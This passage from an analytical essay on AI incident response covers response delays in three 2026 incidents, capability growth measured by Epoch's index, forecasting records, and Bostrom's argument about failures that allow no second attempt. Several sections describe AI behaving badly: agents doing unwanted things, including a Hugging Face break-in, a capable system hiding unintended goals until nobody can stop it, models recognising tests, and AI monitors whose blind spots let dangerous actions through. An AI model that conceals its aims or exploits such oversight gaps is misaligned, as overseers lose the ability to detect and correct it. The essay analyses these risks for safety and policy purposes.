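In the table, a dash marks a stage without a firm date.

| Stage | PHP flaws | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2024 | — | About two months after the tip, including the time to report it |
| Report | 2024 within the team; 11 August 2026 with a working attack | — | Included above; public on 9 October |
| Diagnose | Cause in 2024; full impact from 11 August 2026 | METR's findings in August | By 9 October |
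| Warn | 20 October (early notice); 21 October (details) | By August | 9 October |
| Fix | 21 October | — | Live internet access suspended by 9 October |
| Adopt | Unfinished on 30 October | — | Immediate in Anthropic's evaluations; elsewhere — |
| Slowest stage | Diagnosis and fixing up to the patch; perhaps adoption in the end | Unclear | Noticing |

For PHP and the police tip, most of the measurable delay came while only one organisation had the important information, so outsiders could not offer help. Once the news was out, the warning about PHP reached governments on three continents within a day. A better public forum would have saved hours at that stage, while a better way of deciding, or of searching the company's own records, might have saved months or weeks.

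That pattern is suggestive, but three cases are far too few to establish it. If warning were the slowest stage in a third of all incidents, three incidents picked at random would still include no such case about 30% of the time. These three were also not picked at random. They are famous, and each involved organisations with the staff to investigate and publish. In a small company without such staff, reporting might take longest, or never happen. An incident that somebody prevented by reading a warning would not appear on such a list.

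The cases also differ in kind, since the PHP flaws were ordinary software flaws that AI helped people find, while the other two cases involved AI systems doing things nobody wanted. Many of the dates come from organisations with a reputation to protect, and Lorenc and Adermann cannot both be right about who knew what on the night of 20 October. The boundaries between stages are also partly a matter of judgement. A reader could count PHP's lost 588 days entirely as fixing and blame the team's decisions, or count them as diagnosis and blame a lack of expertise that outsiders might have supplied.

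Organisations could allow a better comparison by recording the date of each of the six stages for every incident, including those that never reach the news. A random sample of 100 incidents would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often each stage is the slowest.

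## Dangers that outrun the response or allow no second attempt

After each of the three failures of 2026, people still had time to act and could try again if the first remedy did not work. Other dangers may not allow this. AI could advance so quickly that remedies arrive after the problem has changed, or a single failure could leave nobody able to correct it.

### How far AI moves while institutions decide

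The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without that feature gained six points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

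The index roughly measures how far AI advances while people decide. The next table applies the rate of 14 points a year to some of the delays described earlier.

| Process | Time | Rise in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| A company's incident report under New York's law | 72 hours | 0.1 points |
| Project Zero's move to a 30-day deadline | 14 months | 16 points |
| PHP's repair, from the end of 2024 | 659 days | 25 points |
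| NIST's report to Congress, once H.R. 9333 is law | Up to 3 years | Up to 42 points |

Actual progress has been faster than this. The best score was about 137 in September 2024, when the House Science Committee approved its first bill on AI incidents. That bill went no further, and its successor had not yet received a floor vote when the best score reached 174. That 37-point rise is about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

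A higher score does not mean a proportional rise in danger, and some old advice, such as keeping a backup out of the agent's reach, still works. Slow procedure is only part of the problem, because even a faster committee would have little settled knowledge to write down. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk-management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose models, and that rapid change has kept scientists from reaching a stable consensus.

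The pace may be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably explains most of the change. If that continued, the figures in the last column would roughly double.

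The speed-up in AI progress may not continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress would then keep accelerating. The second claim also requires extra AI labour to stay useful when computing power for experiments is limited. The speed-up so far rules out the strongest doubts about this, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

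Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Publishing the evidence might help institutions judge how much time they have, but it might also shorten that time. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

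### Crowds as an early warning

Good forecasts could let institutions start responding earlier. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusual accuracy), made predictions about AI and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of those predictions with the outcomes. The institute now surveys a standing panel, whose forecasts appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

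| Question and date of forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022) | 2.3% | 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| AI scores as high as it did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (2022) | 7.2% | 25% | Yes |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (April–May 2026) | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
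| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 (2025) | 20.5% | 20.4% | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024 (2022) | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 (2022) | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution does not explain their errors. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple continuation of past trends. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, and nearly all the forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

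AI has also improved faster than past trends implied. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative, because the best estimate had already reached about 12 hours, though anything from 5 to 66 was plausible. By November the figure was about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

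Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares predictions with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, predicted that AI could reliably complete tasks more than 110 times as long as either company found. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 to 41 times too high. Yet Mowshowitz says the research speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks even if it can't finish a long, messy project alone.

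The mathematics forecasts show that a crowd's predictions can be accurate and still give no warning. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed by the institute, gave only a 2% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by 2027. One reason was that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication and requires that mathematicians generally accept the proof. Mayland will almost certainly be right about 2027, even though the proof already exists. To give early warning, forecasters should predict when an ability first appears rather than when an institution recognises it.

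Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. His estimate was a few months too early for the field as a whole, but much closer than the crowd's. Insiders may know more, although they also have products to promote. Shared forecasts would be more useful if companies gave forecasters some of the unpublished results behind such remarks.

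### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

Even an accurate forecast may not help if people act only after something has gone wrong. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even nuclear accidents like Chernobyl by trial and error. Bostrom argues that this method can't work for existential risks. The argument has three premises:

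1. Learning from a failure requires survivors who can still change course.
2. Some failures would leave no such survivors.
3. Nothing milder comes first to warn of those failures.

It follows that people have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before one has ever happened.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Bostrom's argument requires only that nobody can rule out AI causing a failure of the second kind, though many people doubt that it could. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but they had to treat it as a risk until they knew that. They understood the physics well enough to settle the question by calculation. No theory yet predicts what a new AI model will do as reliably.

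The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1988 that forbidding every trial that might go wrong prevents people from discovering ways to reduce the dangers they already face. This is a good objection to banning small, recoverable experiments, but a weak one to banning an experiment that might kill everyone.

The third premise matters most for shared knowledge, because incident records can help only if incidents have occurred. Bostrom thinks most serious existential risks have no precedent, though he allows exceptions. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate how often large ones occur.

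### Will smaller AI failures give a warning?

A smaller failure can serve as a warning only if it happens before the large one, resembles it closely enough for people to learn from it, and is convincing enough that they act.

Optimists can point out that AI improves in steps and that millions of people use it. A model that can almost cause a disaster should exist months before one that can, and it will probably fail where people can see it. The break-in at Hugging Face may be an example. It did limited damage, and other developers learned from it what their own agents might do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with contributors from 13 countries, describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of losing it. People have also acted on near misses when the stakes were this high. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis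 of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to ban most nuclear tests.

Pessimists reply that the most dangerous system would be the least likely to give a warning. If a capable AI had goals that its developers did not intend, it could best achieve them by behaving well until nobody could stop it. The failures people saw would come from clumsier systems. People can learn from a deleted database to keep better backups, but they learn very little about a model that conceals what it is doing. Developers would train the visible failures away without learning whether a better-hidden problem remained.

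People can also get used to near misses. Engineers found damaged seals in the booster rockets after several space shuttle flights, but managers treated each safe return as evidence that the seals were good enough. In 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The total number of nuclear warheads kept growing for more than 20 years even after the Cuban missile crisis.

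Some invented figures help show where people disagree. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a smaller failure comes first, a 60% chance that it resembles the large one, and a 50% chance that people heed it. The chance that the warning works is then 24%. With five independent warnings, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. But if all five would fail for the same reason, such as a system that hides its real aims, the chance stays at 24%. Better sharing could make people more likely to heed a warning, though it could not help if no warning came. If it raised the chance that people heed a warning from 50% to 80%, the chance that a single warning works would rise from 24% to 38%.

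Bostrom's third premise, taken literally, is probably too strong for AI, since milder failures have already happened. A weaker version still supports his conclusion, because nobody can count on a milder failure that people will recognise and act on in time. People should learn what they can from small incidents, but they shouldn't wait for a bigger one before working on prevention.

### Can tests replace accidents?

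Researchers can provoke a failure in a test where it does little harm, as Hubinger's team at Anthropic did by training models to have hidden bad behaviour. If tests and near misses provide the same lessons as accidents, people can learn by trial and error without a disaster.

Testing works better for showing that a system is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent tests, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If customers then ran the system a million times a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day. No practical number of random tests is enough for a failure that must not happen even once. Testers can do better by creating the conditions most likely to cause the failure, but they have to think of those conditions first.

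The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, which suggests many current ones do not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring abilities is getting harder too.

Even a thousand well-recorded near misses would not be enough to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from small ones because they know roughly how the number of impacts falls as size increases, but nobody knows the equivalent pattern for AI failures. Near misses could still reveal how safeguards fail, which may be more useful.

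### Using AI to speed up the human side

If AI speeds up the dangers, people could also use it to speed up their response. The results so far depend heavily on how easily someone can check the work. In the studies described earlier, AI was good at finding software flaws, less reliable than Microsoft's staff at changing code, and behind experts at judging safety research proposals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but training is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. AI therefore helps most with finding and fixing flaws, and least with deciding which danger matters.

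Summaries and forecasts fall in between. An AI summary can save an editor from reading 20 articles, but it can also mislead, as the OECD's summary of Grigorev's accident did. Professional forecasters still beat AI programs in a public tournament in spring 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining the two. That is plausible, since people and programs may make different mistakes, though Good Judgment makes its money from human forecasters.

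People may come to depend on the systems they are supposed to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand or verify the result. Suppose an AI monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both, but if the reviewer reads only what the monitor flags, at least 10% do. Checking with a second copy of the same model may add little, because it is likely to miss the same things.

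Developers can reduce this dependence by having people examine a random sample of the original records without the monitor's help, and by using monitors from different companies. Both take time, so AI will speed up a trustworthy response by less than it speeds up the individual tasks. AI also does little to speed up adoption, which often takes the longest.

### Buying time with staged access

Another approach is to delay the danger through staged access. A developer gives a new ability to selected defenders first and to everyone else later, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The defenders use the interval to find and repair weaknesses. This works if they finish before attackers get the same ability elsewhere.

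One likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues put such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 146 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. The next table compares possible delays with the hypothetical 300-day response described earlier and its 192-day version with faster sharing, assuming that the response starts when the defenders get access.

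| Time until attackers have the ability | 300-day response | 192-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 209 days late | 101 days late |
| 7 months | 87 days late | 21 days early |
| 12 months | 65 days early | 173 days early |

Better sharing affects whether defenders finish in time only in the middle row. Three months is too short even with better sharing, and twelve months is enough without it.

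Glasswing suggests that seven months may not be enough time to patch software. In early November, seven months after the project began, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch. That month Bogaart and colleagues described an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from published fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome. Still, attackers without special access can now do some of what made Mythos worrying.

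Defenders can use the extra time well only if they have certain information:

- Who is exposed, and who has the authority to change each system. Otherwise the developer may give access to the biggest companies and miss the volunteers who maintain the code they use.
- A test for each repair, so that defenders can confirm it works against the new ability.
- A current estimate of how far behind other models are, so that everyone knows roughly when the head start will end.
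- A count of repairs that users have actually installed. A developer that counts only reports or patches may open access too early.

Most of this can be public without helping an attacker much, although a list of unrepaired systems should stay private.

Staged access does not address a danger that arises inside the developer's company, as the Hugging Face break-in did. A model can also speed up AI research before any customer sees it. In such cases, the developer needs to have agreed in advance on what would make it slow down. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause.

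In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. A disagreement of a few months matters more when progress is fast. At 28 points a year, twice the recent trend, three months of progress is seven points, more than the gap between the last two record holders. A threshold can give people more time to respond only if somebody outside the company can see enough of the evidence to say when it has been crossed, and if crossing it obliges the company to act.
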